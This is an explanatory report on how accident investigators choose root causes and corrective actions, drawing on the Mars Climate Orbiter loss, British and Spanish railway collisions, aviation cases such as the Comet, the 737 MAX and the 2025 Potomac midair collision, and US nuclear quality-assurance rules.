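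NASA's board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the Small Forces software. It listed eight contributing causes:

1. The team did not detect that it was modelling the spacecraft's velocity changes wrongly.
2. The navigators were unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
3. The team did not make the fifth course correction.
4. Systems engineering did not adequately cover the move from development to operations.
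5. Different parts of the project communicated poorly.
6. The navigation team had too few people.
7. Staff had too little training.
8. The project did not adequately verify and validate the ground software.

The board took its definitions from a draft NASA procedure. A root cause was "the first causal action or failure to act that could have been controlled systematically" along the chain of events. A contributing cause was something that led to the root cause or made the mishap more severe.

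The two definitions conflict. Anything that led to the root cause must have come before it, and if the organisation could have controlled that earlier factor, it better fits the word "first". For example, the board found that the developers needed more training in the specification, which NASA or its contractor could have provided before the developers wrote the software. Under the board's definition, inadequate training could therefore be the root cause, but the board listed it seventh among the contributing causes.

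The DOE definitions used earlier also lead to a different answer. The wrong units resemble the failed seal in DOE's example of a leak. Correcting them prevents the same error from recurring, but not a wrong sign or a misplaced decimal point in the next program. Better verification could catch all three errors, so inadequate verification is closer to a root cause in DOE's sense.

Cut sets offer a more formal way to choose root causes. In one approach that Chris Johnson describes, root causes are the basic events that appear in every minimal cut set. In the tree above, the wrong data (W) and the missing course correction (N) both do, so both are root causes. But if an undetected error always rules out a correction, N can be removed from the tree. The cut sets become {W, A} and {W, B}, and the wrong data are the only root cause. The result still depends on a judgement about how the team would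 have behaved.

The board had good reasons for singling out the units error. The evidence for it was the strongest, and navigators had confirmed its effect by recalculating the path. Nobody could run a similar test of what would have happened with better communication. NASA had also asked the board to concentrate first on whatever would help the Polar Lander, which was due to reach Mars on 3 December, and the lander's team could check for the same mistake before then.

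These reasons justify putting the units error first on a list of things to check, but they do not show that it mattered more than the failures that let it through. JPL's managers seem to have recognized this from the start. Tom Gavin, who oversaw the laboratory's project managers, said that "a single error like this should not have caused the loss of Climate Orbiter". The laboratory's director, Edward Stone, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. The board also wrote that mistakes happen on spacecraft projects and that other processes usually catch them.

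Chris Johnson found different root causes by assigning each causal factor to a level of management. At JPL, these included the feeling that orbiting Mars was routine, and a relationship with Lockheed Martin so close that it discouraged independent review. At NASA headquarters, they included a failure to explain what "Faster, Better, Cheaper" meant for individual missions. These explanations go deeper than the units error, but they are less certain. In his method, tier diagramming, the analyst places each factor as high in the organisation as possible, so he was likely to find root causes among senior managers. He presents his tables as one view to start a discussion.

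The scope of an investigation also affects where it stops. By his count, the board's first report did not mention any involvement by NASA headquarters, its second mentioned headquarters four times, and a later independent review of the Mars programme mentioned it about fifty times. He also cites research in which trained analysts using the same technique reached considerably different findings about the same incident. The board's evidence supports the units error as a cause, but it does not require treating that cause differently from the other eight.

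### Choosing corrective actions

Each corrective action should address a particular cause, and someone should be responsible for carrying it out. NASA's board recommended checking the units throughout the Polar Lander project and auditing all data that passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin. For the weaknesses in navigation, it called for a third navigator, more training and a comparison of results from different methods. It also wanted the team to rehearse a fifth correction and set criteria for deciding whether to make it.

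A manager can verify some of these actions, such as adding a third navigator or auditing every file. It is much harder to tell whether staff have followed the advice to be sceptics and raise all their concerns. Safety specialists in other fields rank actions by strength, with redesign above training and reminders. A stronger solution to the units error would be to label each file with its units and make the navigation software reject any file with the wrong ones. This would work even when staff were new or tired.

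The board published its report on 10 November, just over three weeks before the landing. The lander was already on its way to Mars, so the team could still change procedures, staffing and some software, but not the hardware. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Failure Board Releases Report* (1999), a press release from the same day, says that JPL had appointed a new senior manager for the work and was preparing detailed fault trees for the rest of the mission.

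### Checking that the actions worked

Testing the barriers is a better way to judge a corrective action than waiting to see whether the accident happens again. At the illustrative risk of 0.0014, NASA would lose about one orbiter in 700 to this sequence of events, so a successful next mission would be almost no evidence that the corrective action had worked. A project could instead put a file with the wrong units into a rehearsal and see whether anyone notices, or measure how long navigators take to resolve a reported discrepancy. The board's second report (NASA, 2000) includes metrics with its recommendations, and a checklist for project managers and review boards.

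The Polar Lander provided an earlier but imperfect test. Its team did make a fifth course correction, six and a half hours before the lander was due to enter the atmosphere. NASA then lost contact as planned, because the lander had to turn its antenna away from Earth, and never heard from it again.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could not be certain of the cause. They concluded that its engines had probably shut down too early. As Chris Johnson explains, sensors in the legs could give a brief false touchdown signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres above the ground. The software could store that signal and turn the engines off in response at 40 metres. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.5.

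If that explanation is right, checking the units could not have saved the lander. Its system requirements included a clause that might have alerted engineers to the false signals, but nobody had carried it over into the software specification, so the tests did not cover it. The lander was already in flight when NASA lost the orbiter, which left little time to find such a gap. Even so, the board had made a relevant recommendation under its eighth contributing cause, where it told the lander's team to draw up a matrix for verifying every project requirement.

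## How did railway accident inquiries change railway safety rules?

Britain's first railway inspectors were in a weaker position than NASA's board, which advised an agency that could order its own projects to change. Parliament created the Railway Inspectorate in 1840 as part of the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. The inspectors were army engineers who could examine a line, investigate an accident and publish their findings, but they could not make the private companies that owned the railways act on them.

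They investigated one of their first accidents that August, at Howden in Yorkshire. A large iron casting had fallen from a moving wagon and derailed the carriages behind it, killing five passengers. Sir Frederick Smith, the first head of the inspectorate, found that railway staff had not tied the casting down securely.

### Decades of the same advice

From 1842 the Board of Trade could delay the opening of a new line that it considered unsafe, but it had little hold over lines already in use. In the following decades, inspectors kept recommending the same safeguards:

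- Block working: signalmen divide the line into sections and let only one train into each section at a time. Under the older time-interval system, they sent a train off a fixed number of minutes after the last one, without knowing whether that one was still moving.
- Interlocking: a mechanism links points and signals, so that a signalman cannot clear a signal for a route unless the points are set for it.
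- Continuous brakes: the driver can brake every carriage, instead of relying on the engine and on guards with handbrakes.

Companies objected to the cost and argued that staff would become careless if they relied on machinery. The inspectors found fault with management as well as individual workers. In 1868 loose wagons carrying paraffin ran downhill into the Irish Mail at Abergele in Wales, and 33 people died. The inquest blamed two brakemen, but the Board of Trade also strongly criticised their employer. Its inspector complained that railway companies issued good rules and then let staff break them every day.

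In Acts of 1873 and 1878, Parliament first required companies to report how far they had adopted block working, interlocking and continuous brakes. The Board of Trade could then show which companies lagged behind, but it still couldn't force them to adopt these measures.

### Armagh, 1889

On 12 June 1889 a Sunday school excursion left Armagh, in what is now Northern Ireland, with about 940 passengers. The driver had protested that 15 carriages were too many for his engine, and the train stalled near the top of a long, steep climb. The official in charge decided to divide the train so that the engine could take the front five carriages to the next station and come back for the other ten.

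The train's continuous brakes were not automatic. The driver applied them by creating a vacuum in a pipe running the length of the train, so they no longer worked on the rear carriages once the crew disconnected the pipe. Only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels held those carriages. As the engine started, the front carriages rolled back slightly and bumped the rear ones, which crushed the stones and began to run downhill.

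Staff at Armagh used the time-interval system and had sent the next passenger train about twenty minutes after the excursion train. They had no way of knowing that the excursion train had stalled. The runaway carriages hit the second train on the hill, killing 80 people and injuring about 260.

The direct cause was that the handbrake did not hold ten full carriages. The inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, put much of the blame on the official who had divided the train, but he also criticised the type of brake. In an automatic vacuum brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so disconnecting the pipe applies them. The company had chosen a simpler brake, and had kept the time-interval system despite years of official advice against it.

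The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It gave the Board of Trade power to order any company to adopt block working, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on its passenger services. Automatic brakes would have held the rear carriages in place. Block working would have kept the second train at Armagh, although the runaway carriages would still have rolled back towards the town. Interlocking would have made no difference, and the Act included it because of other accidents.

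Parliament could legislate so quickly because the inspectors had already worked out what to require. But Parliament had received most of their advice decades earlier, and gave the Board these powers only after 80 people had died. The Act also made companies report when staff in safety-critical jobs worked excessive hours, which were still a concern 99 years later.

### Clapham Junction, 1988

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, although its driver had not passed a red signal. It then struck an empty train travelling the other way. Thirty-five people died.

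The signals depended on track circuits, in which a weak current flows through the rails to a relay. The signal can show green only while the relay has power. A train's wheels divert the current, so the relay switches off and the signal behind the train turns red. A power failure has the same effect, so most faults stop trains. Engineers call a fault that leaves the system in a dangerous state a "wrong-side failure".

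About two weeks before the crash, a technician renewing the wiring left an old wire in place, still live at one end. Later work nearby moved it against its former terminal. The wire then supplied current to the relay even when a train was standing on the track, so the signal behind that train did not turn red. Anthony Hidden, the barrister who led the public inquiry, traced this direct cause to how British Rail, the state railway, trained, supervised and scheduled its staff.

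| What went wrong | Organisational cause | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The technician left the old wire loose | Nobody had trained him properly or corrected his working habits | The industry introduced formal licences for signalling staff |
| Nobody counted the wires afterwards, which would have revealed the extra one | The supervisor was busy with other work, and staff did not understand the testing instructions | Someone independent of the installation work had to test it |
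| The technician was tired, after one day off in 13 weeks | The project relied on weekend work and overtime | The industry limited shifts to 12 hours and the working week to 72 |

Fatigue is the hardest of these causes to test. Some of the technician's mistakes were long-standing habits, which more rest would not have changed. Fatigue better explains the mistakes he did not usually make. The limits on hours were still sensible, because other tired technicians could make different mistakes.

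Hidden's 93 recommendations went beyond the causes of the Clapham crash and included automatic train protection (ATP), which brakes a train if it is going too fast to stop at a red signal. ATP would not have helped at Clapham, because the signal was not red. British Rail tried ATP on two routes but decided in the 1990s that fitting it nationally would cost too much.

### Ladbroke Grove, 1999

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London, and his train hit a First Great Western express almost head-on, killing 31 people. A working automatic train protection (ATP) system would have prevented the collision.

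The driver was among the dead, so nobody could ask him what he had seen. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded that the driver had probably thought the signal meant he could proceed. Overhead equipment obscured the signal, and low sunlight made it harder to read. The driver had also qualified less than two weeks before the accident.

Drivers had passed this signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Every driver on the route was in danger because Railtrack, which owned the track, had not properly reviewed how visible the signal was, and Thames Trains had not taught its new drivers about the signal's record.

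Two months before the Ladbroke Grove crash, the government had made the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) compulsory by the end of 2003. TPWS is a cheaper alternative to ATP that applies the brakes at selected signals if a train passes them at red or approaches too fast. The crash added to the pressure to install TPWS but did not prompt the original rule.

The crash had a more direct effect on who investigates accidents. Cullen found that the Railway Inspectorate had not pressed Railtrack hard enough. Since the inspectorate also investigated accidents, it could end up judging its own work. He recommended an independent investigator, and the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) began work on 17 October 2005.

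### An investigator without the power to compel

Britain's railway regulator, accident investigator and industry are now independent of one another. In RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), chief inspector Andrew Hall says this structure has made the railway safer, partly because of its "little bit of inbuilt conflict".

Like the inspectors of 1840, RAIB cannot force a company to accept its advice. It made 1,892 recommendations in its first 20 years. Most go to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which must make sure companies consider them and act where required. By the end of 2025, the authorities had closed 67.9% of the recommendations made from 2020 to 2024. ORR can close a recommendation if a company justifies taking no action, so this figure does not measure how many hazards the industry has removed.

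After a collision at Salisbury in 2021, for example, RAIB asked Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, to reconsider its decision not to apply newer TPWS design rules to existing signals. Network Rail concluded that a national programme would not be reasonably practicable, and ORR closed the recommendation. RAIB still lists the risk as a concern.

A more recent collision has raised the question of which signals should have TPWS. On 19 June 2026 a train from Corby ran into a stationary train near Elstow in Bedfordshire, killing its driver and injuring more than 160 passengers. The train in front had stopped because of a fault in its warning system, according to Railnews (2026). RAIB has established that the Corby train passed a red signal at 58 mph but is still investigating why (White, *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*). The drivers' union Aslef told the Morning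 Star that TPWS could have prevented the collision if that part of the line had had it, but RAIB has not made that finding.

### Talerddig, 2024

RAIB has completed its investigation of a collision in mid Wales that killed one passenger. On 21 October 2024, a westbound train was due to wait in a passing loop at Talerddig, on a mostly single-track line. It slid through the loop and hit an oncoming train about 1,080 metres beyond where it should have stopped.

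RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) identifies three causal factors. The rails were slippery, though not exceptionally so for October. The train approached too fast to slow down with the grip available. No sand was put on the rails, because the train's automatic sanding system failed and the driver did not use the manual one.

RAIB states these findings without qualification, but it is less certain about some of the explanations. It calls a factor "probable" if it is highly likely to have applied, and "possible" if there is some evidence but considerably more doubt. It judged electrical faults to be the probable reason the automatic sander failed. Staff at the operator, Transport for Wales, had regularly checked the sander with a test button, but the button could release sand even when a hidden fault would stop the sander from working in service. RAIB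 states without qualification that this weakness in the company's checks was an underlying factor, its term for a cause in management or organisation.

RAIB lists another underlying factor, but only as a possible one. The signalling system's safety model assumed that trains would brake predictably even on slippery rails. That assumption allowed smaller safety margins but made the sanders more important, and RAIB found no evidence that the companies involved had realised this.

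Some press coverage focused on the driver. Lancefield reports in *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* that investigators calculated the train would have stopped in the loop if the driver had used the manual sander when the emergency brake came on. But the driver had never used the sander and did not remember any training on it, and a survey found that other drivers were unclear about when to use it.

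RAIB made nine recommendations, including improving sanding equipment and driver training and strengthening protection against overruns. One builds on a recommendation from the Salisbury investigation about how well treatments for slippery rails work. ORR had closed that earlier recommendation after the industry did research, although the research left gaps. RAIB could not determine how much a different treatment would have helped at Talerddig, so the accident does not prove that ORR was wrong to close the earlier recommendation.

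### Adamuz, 2026

Spanish investigators are still trying to explain a worse accident, in which 46 people died. On 18 January 2026 a high-speed train derailed near Adamuz, in southern Spain, and a train on the other track hit it 15 seconds later. According to Sur in English's *Broken track caused Adamuz train crash, black boxes reveal* (2026), Spain's rail accident commission, the CIAF, found that a broken rail caused the derailment and that both trains' brakes were working.

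Police are conducting a separate investigation for a judge. Saíz-Pardo and Balín (2026) write in *Spanish police report* that the voltage in the track circuit fell from about 2 volts to 1.5 about 22 hours before the derailment, which is consistent with a broken rail. The system would have raised an alarm only below 0.78 volts. Police say nobody had set it to warn at the higher voltage because the method was unreliable on this line. The drop is easy to interpret now, but no controller received an alert at the time.

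Investigators have not yet established why the rail broke. The fracture was at a weld between rails made in 1989 and 2023, according to *Adamuz train crash* (Barbotta, 2026). In April, Saíz-Pardo and Balín reported that police were examining whether the welder had made a mistake or used the wrong kit. Adif, which manages the track, said the kit had been recorded incorrectly, but the CIAF doubted some of the paperwork.

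By November the CIAF, now called AITAT, had made its first recommendation before finishing its final report, according to El Español's *La AITAT cree que el choque de Adamuz fue por una "rotura* (2026). The recommendation called for measures to detect broken rails. AITAT's experts believed that detecting the break would "in all probability" have prevented the derailment, according to Sáiz-Pardo's *Adamuz accident investigators warn of risk of another tragedy* (2026). The investigators can recommend detection before they know why the weld failed, because it would also protect trains from rails that break for other reasons.

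RAIB says it is inappropriate to use its reports to assign blame or liability. But the president of the Spanish commission, the CIAF, said in June that he hoped his report could serve as evidence in the court case, according to Canal Sur's *La CIAF sostiene que están claras las causas del accidente de Adamuz* (2026). Using it as evidence could help the judge, but it could also make witnesses more guarded.

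## How does aviation investigate accidents, and why are causes kept apart from blame?

The head of the Spanish rail commission hoped that a court would use his report as evidence. Aviation, by contrast, has international rules meant to keep accident investigations and court cases apart. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains these rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under the current edition, *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

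People can still sue or prosecute, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires those proceedings to be separate from the investigation. The reason is largely practical, since witnesses who fear prosecution may say little and a manufacturer may hold back test results. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, argues that the no-blame rule and investigators' independence together allow them to review crucial evidence. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count how many statements witnesses withhold out of fear.

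The Annex also limits the disclosure of evidence such as cockpit voice recordings and witness statements. Under paragraph 5.12, which appears in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), a state can release these records for purposes other than investigation only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to current and future investigations. In the United States, investigators may not publish cockpit audio, but they publish the relevant parts of the transcript.

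### Who investigates

The state where the accident happened leads the investigation. The state that registered the aircraft, the state that oversees the airline, and the states where the aircraft was designed and assembled can each appoint a representative. A state whose citizens died has a smaller role. Its expert may visit the scene, see the facts that the lead state releases and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

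Investigators also need independence from the regulator, as Lord Cullen concluded after Ladbroke Grove. The United States had begun to learn this after a 1935 airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The government bureau that investigated the crash also ran the radio beacons that guided aircraft. It blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the bureau. Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within the Department of Transportation in 1967, and a 1974 law removed it from the department. The department still includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control.

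The NTSB still depends on companies for expertise. Under its "party system", the airline, the manufacturer and the unions supply specialists who help gather the facts but take no part in the analysis. The manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but it may also have the most to lose from the findings.

The NTSB publishes its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives, but it does not have to accept them. Like RAIB in Britain, the NTSB has to rely on its evidence and on publicity to get its recommendations adopted.

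### The Comet in the water tank

Investigators can seldom repeat an accident to test their explanation, but British engineers came close to doing so in 1954. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had entered service two years earlier. On 10 January 1954, one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying Comets while engineers looked for the cause. They thought fire was the most likely cause and modified the aircraft to guard against it and other possible faults. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

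The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, suspected metal fatigue. Repeated loading can make cracks grow in metal that would easily withstand the same load once. A Comet's cabin expanded slightly each time the aircraft climbed into thinner air and contracted as it descended.

To test this, the engineers put the fuselage of another Comet in a large water tank. They repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in the cabin by pumping water in and letting it out, while jacks flexed the wings. They used water because it barely compresses, so it stores little energy. Compressed air would have made the cabin explode when it failed and destroyed much of the evidence.

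That Comet had already made about 1,230 pressurised flights. Its cabin tore open from the corner of a window after the equivalent of about 1,830 more, or about 3,060 in total. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft only 900. The difference is unsurprising because fatigue life varies widely even between parts of the same design.

The test showed that a Comet could fail in this way, but the engineers needed the wreckage to show that the one near Elba had. The Royal Navy had raised much of it from the sea. They found signs of fatigue beside an opening for a radio aerial in the cabin roof. Paint marks on a wing showed that pieces of the cabin had struck it, so the cabin had burst while the wing was still attached. The wreckage of the Comet lost near Naples lay too deep to recover, so the investigators said only that the same explanation appeared to apply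 to that crash.

They also had to explain why de Havilland's own tests had been reassuring. The company had put a section of cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles before it failed, but had earlier loaded the same section to twice the working pressure to prove its strength. The overload slightly stretched the metal where the stress was highest. When the pressure dropped, the surrounding metal squeezed those spots, which slowed the growth of cracks. The strength test had therefore made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins that carried passengers.

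Later Comets had thicker skin and rounder windows. Manufacturers also learned to test strength and fatigue on separate airframes, and designers increasingly used "fail-safe" structures, in which other parts carry the load if one cracks. The inadequate testing is a better candidate for the root cause, in DOE's sense, than the window corners, because better tests could also reveal weak points elsewhere in the structure and in other aircraft.

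### Reporting the accidents that did not happen

Investigators found the Comet's weakness only after two crashes. A near miss can reveal a hazard without killing anyone, but only if the people involved report it and the report reaches others at risk.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Air traffic control had cleared the plane for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately, although that altitude was safe only closer to the airport. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

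The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In August 1975 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, agreed to run it instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, then publish the reports in a database and send out alerts about urgent hazards.

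The FAA funds the system and offers an incentive to use it. If someone who broke a rule sends in a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence. It can still record the violation, and the immunity has limits:

- The violation must have been inadvertent.
- It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

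Accidents and crimes are also outside the confidentiality rules, so a pilot cannot use the system to hide them.

Because reporting is voluntary, the database cannot show how often a problem occurs. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots are reporting.

### The 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Official investigators largely agreed on what the aircraft had done but disagreed about how to describe the causes.

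Both accidents involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. According to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, Boeing added it so that the MAX would handle like the previous 737, which kept retraining to a minimum. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

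In October 2019, Indonesia's investigation committee, the KNKT, published its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, which lists nine contributing factors in chronological order and states that the order does not show how much each one contributed. The report counts anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe as a contributing factor, so these are "causal factors" in the terms used earlier.

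The list starts with Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, which had helped to justify using a single sensor. Pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, and the warning that should appear when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor by about 21 degrees, and nobody had noticed. The crew of the previous flight had the same problem and landed safely, but did not fully record it in the maintenance log.

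The last factor concerns the crew of the accident flight. The captain kept countering MCAS with the electric trim, which adjusts the tail to relieve the force on the controls. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining what he had been doing, and the first officer did not use the trim enough. The first officer already had difficulties with aircraft handling noted in his training records.

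The KNKT avoided ranking these factors, but Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, wrote that the investigators had found Boeing to be the catalyst for the events. She added that the accident also needed the other factors.

The corrective actions taken after the first crash did not prevent the second. In early November 2018 Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on how to respond to MCAS, and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both left the software unchanged and relied on pilots to recognise the problem and follow a checklist. In the Ethiopian accident the sensor failed differently, but MCAS again acted on the false reading. The KNKT records that Boeing later redesigned the software to compare both sensors and keep MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. That would protect against either kind of sensor fault, whereas recalibrating Lion Air's sensor would not have helped the Ethiopian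 aircraft.

### What the investigators disagreed about

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) released its final report in December 2022. The report gave the most probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS, and called the system's activation "unrecoverable", according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says the report's ten contributing factors focused on the design of MCAS and on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

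The NTSB, which represented the United States as the country that designed and built the aircraft, agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause. But it argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the finding should include this. The EAIB attributed the false reading to an electrical fault in the sensor. The American and French investigators instead thought a bird had struck the sensor's vane, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

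Under Annex 13, participating states have 60 days to comment on a draft report, and the lead state must either amend the report or, if the commenting state asks, append its comments. The EAIB left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them on its website.

Each side had an interest in the result. The Ethiopian government owned the airline and the EAIB was part of the transport ministry, while Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. France's investigators, the BEA, had less reason to shift attention away from Boeing, whose main rival, Airbus, is based in Toulouse. The BEA (2023) accepted Ethiopia's conclusions about MCAS but objected to the analysis of the crew, particularly before MCAS activated. The BEA's support makes it harder to dismiss the NTSB's objection as a defence of an American company.

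The counterfactual test does not settle the dispute, because both MCAS and the crew's use of thrust count as causal factors. Without MCAS, the Ethiopian aircraft would almost certainly not have crashed. If the crew had reduced thrust early, the aircraft would have been slower and its tail easier to adjust by hand, so they might have recovered. The evidence for MCAS is stronger, but leaving out the crew's use of thrust would miss a safety lesson, because crews may need the same skills in a failure unrelated to MCAS.

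But including it can also mislead. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the Ethiopian flight, told AviationPros he feared the objections would create doubt about the main cause of both accidents. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, accepted Boeing's responsibility but considered the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed". Blame was handled separately from the investigation, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

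### The collision near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) traces the collision to a combination of a published helicopter route, a busy control tower and a mistaken sighting.

A controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner when it was about 6.5 nautical miles away and its lights were among those of several others. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. Poor radio reception had kept the crew from hearing that the airliner was now heading for a different runway. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch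 for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind".

The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter was above its route's 200-foot limit, and the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how inaccurate their altimeters could be. But even at 200 feet, the helicopter would have passed less than 80 feet below the airliner. The FAA had put the route there without any procedure to keep helicopters and airplanes apart.

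Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times. Air traffic staff repeatedly raised concerns, but nobody changed the route before the collision. The Dulles crash had already shown the need to collect and share reports of near misses. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA had data on such close encounters but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time.

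The FAA had also failed to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations, including one for cockpit equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. The NTSB calculated that a system using such equipment could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. It removed part of the route from its charts in March 2025, three days after the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation.

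### Four levels of human error

Investigators can sort findings like these using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for the US Navy and Marine Corps in the 1990s, drawing on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which accidents pass through holes in several layers of defence. Analysts start with what someone did wrong and work upwards through the organisation. The examples below come from the NTSB's findings, but the levels assigned to them are only illustrative.

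| Level | What it covers | Example from the Washington collision |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception, and violations of rules | The instructor pilot reported seeing the airliner without positively identifying it |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Surroundings, the operators' mental and physical state, and teamwork | It was dark, with a background of city lights, and radio reception was poor |
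| Unsafe supervision | Poor oversight or planning, known problems left uncorrected, and supervisors' own violations | The tower combined two control positions in heavy traffic without a structured assessment of the risk |
| Organisational influences | Resources, organisational climate and processes | The FAA did not regularly review its helicopter routes |

The standard categories let analysts compare hundreds of accidents and see which problems recur. But the counts depend on what the original investigators looked for. If they rarely examined management, it will seem to have caused few accidents. HFACS also suits aircraft operators better than manufacturers. It has no obvious place for Boeing's decision to rely on one sensor. Some later versions add a fifth level for influences from outside the organisation.

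### Should investigators name a probable cause?

Congress requires the NTSB to establish the "cause or probable cause" of an accident, as the NTSB (2026) told a congressional hearing on the Washington collision. The phrase goes back to the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. The board's members vote on the wording at the end of a major investigation.

Supporters of the practice can point out that it forces investigators to reach a conclusion. The Washington case produced 74 findings, and a reader needs to know which of them explain the accident. Because the cause only has to be "probable", investigators can also name one when the evidence falls short of proof, as it often does when the crew are dead.

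The main objection is that choosing among causes requires judgement as well as evidence. In 1991 a Continental Express aircraft broke up over Texas, killing 14 people, because mechanics had left 47 screws out of its tail. Most of the board attributed the accident to maintenance and inspection staff who had not followed procedures, and listed management as a contributing factor. One member, John Lauber, had the same evidence about the screws but dissented. He wanted the probable cause to include management's failure to establish a culture in which staff followed procedures.

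In the same year C. O. Miller, a former head of the NTSB's aviation safety bureau, argued for abandoning the term "probable cause". Critics like him worry that readers will treat the probable cause as the only cause and pay less attention to the others. The term also makes people more likely to read the finding as a verdict. US law bars the board's reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, but newspapers can still use them to decide who was at fault.

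Annex 13 allows investigators to report causes, contributing factors or both. Canada's investigators list "findings as to causes and contributing factors", and Australia's have replaced "probable cause" with contributing factors. These lists better reflect an accident's complexity, but if they don't show which factors mattered most, readers will decide for themselves, as Molloy did for Lion Air. An investigator who believes that one cause mattered more than the others should say so and explain why.

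The NTSB's finding on the Washington collision shows how much the term can cover. It starts with the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It then describes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded tower, and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors as "also causal", and lists five contributing factors. Listing the crew first would have given the public a very different impression, but the case for moving the route would have been the same.

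## How did nuclear power make root cause analysis a legal duty?

Federal law requires a company that runs a US nuclear plant to investigate its own serious problems, whereas the NTSB investigates companies from outside and cannot force them to act on its findings. The duty comes from Criterion XVI, one of 18 quality assurance rules in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission, for which William Johnson later designed his Management Oversight and Risk Tree, adopted Appendix B in 1970.

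Criterion XVI requires the operator to promptly identify and correct any "condition adverse to quality", such as a malfunction or a defective part. If the condition is significant, the operator must also determine its cause and take corrective action "to preclude repetition", then document both and report them to management. The NRC's *§ 72.172 Corrective action* places nearly the same duty on companies that store spent fuel.

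The rule prescribes no method and does not use the term "root cause". But it requires operators to "preclude" repetition, which is stricter than DOE's "minimise". A repeat of the same failure is evidence that the operator misjudged the cause or chose a weak remedy, and inspectors can cite it as a violation. The requirement applies only to "significant" problems, and the plant's own staff are the first to decide which problems qualify.

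### How the regulator enforces it

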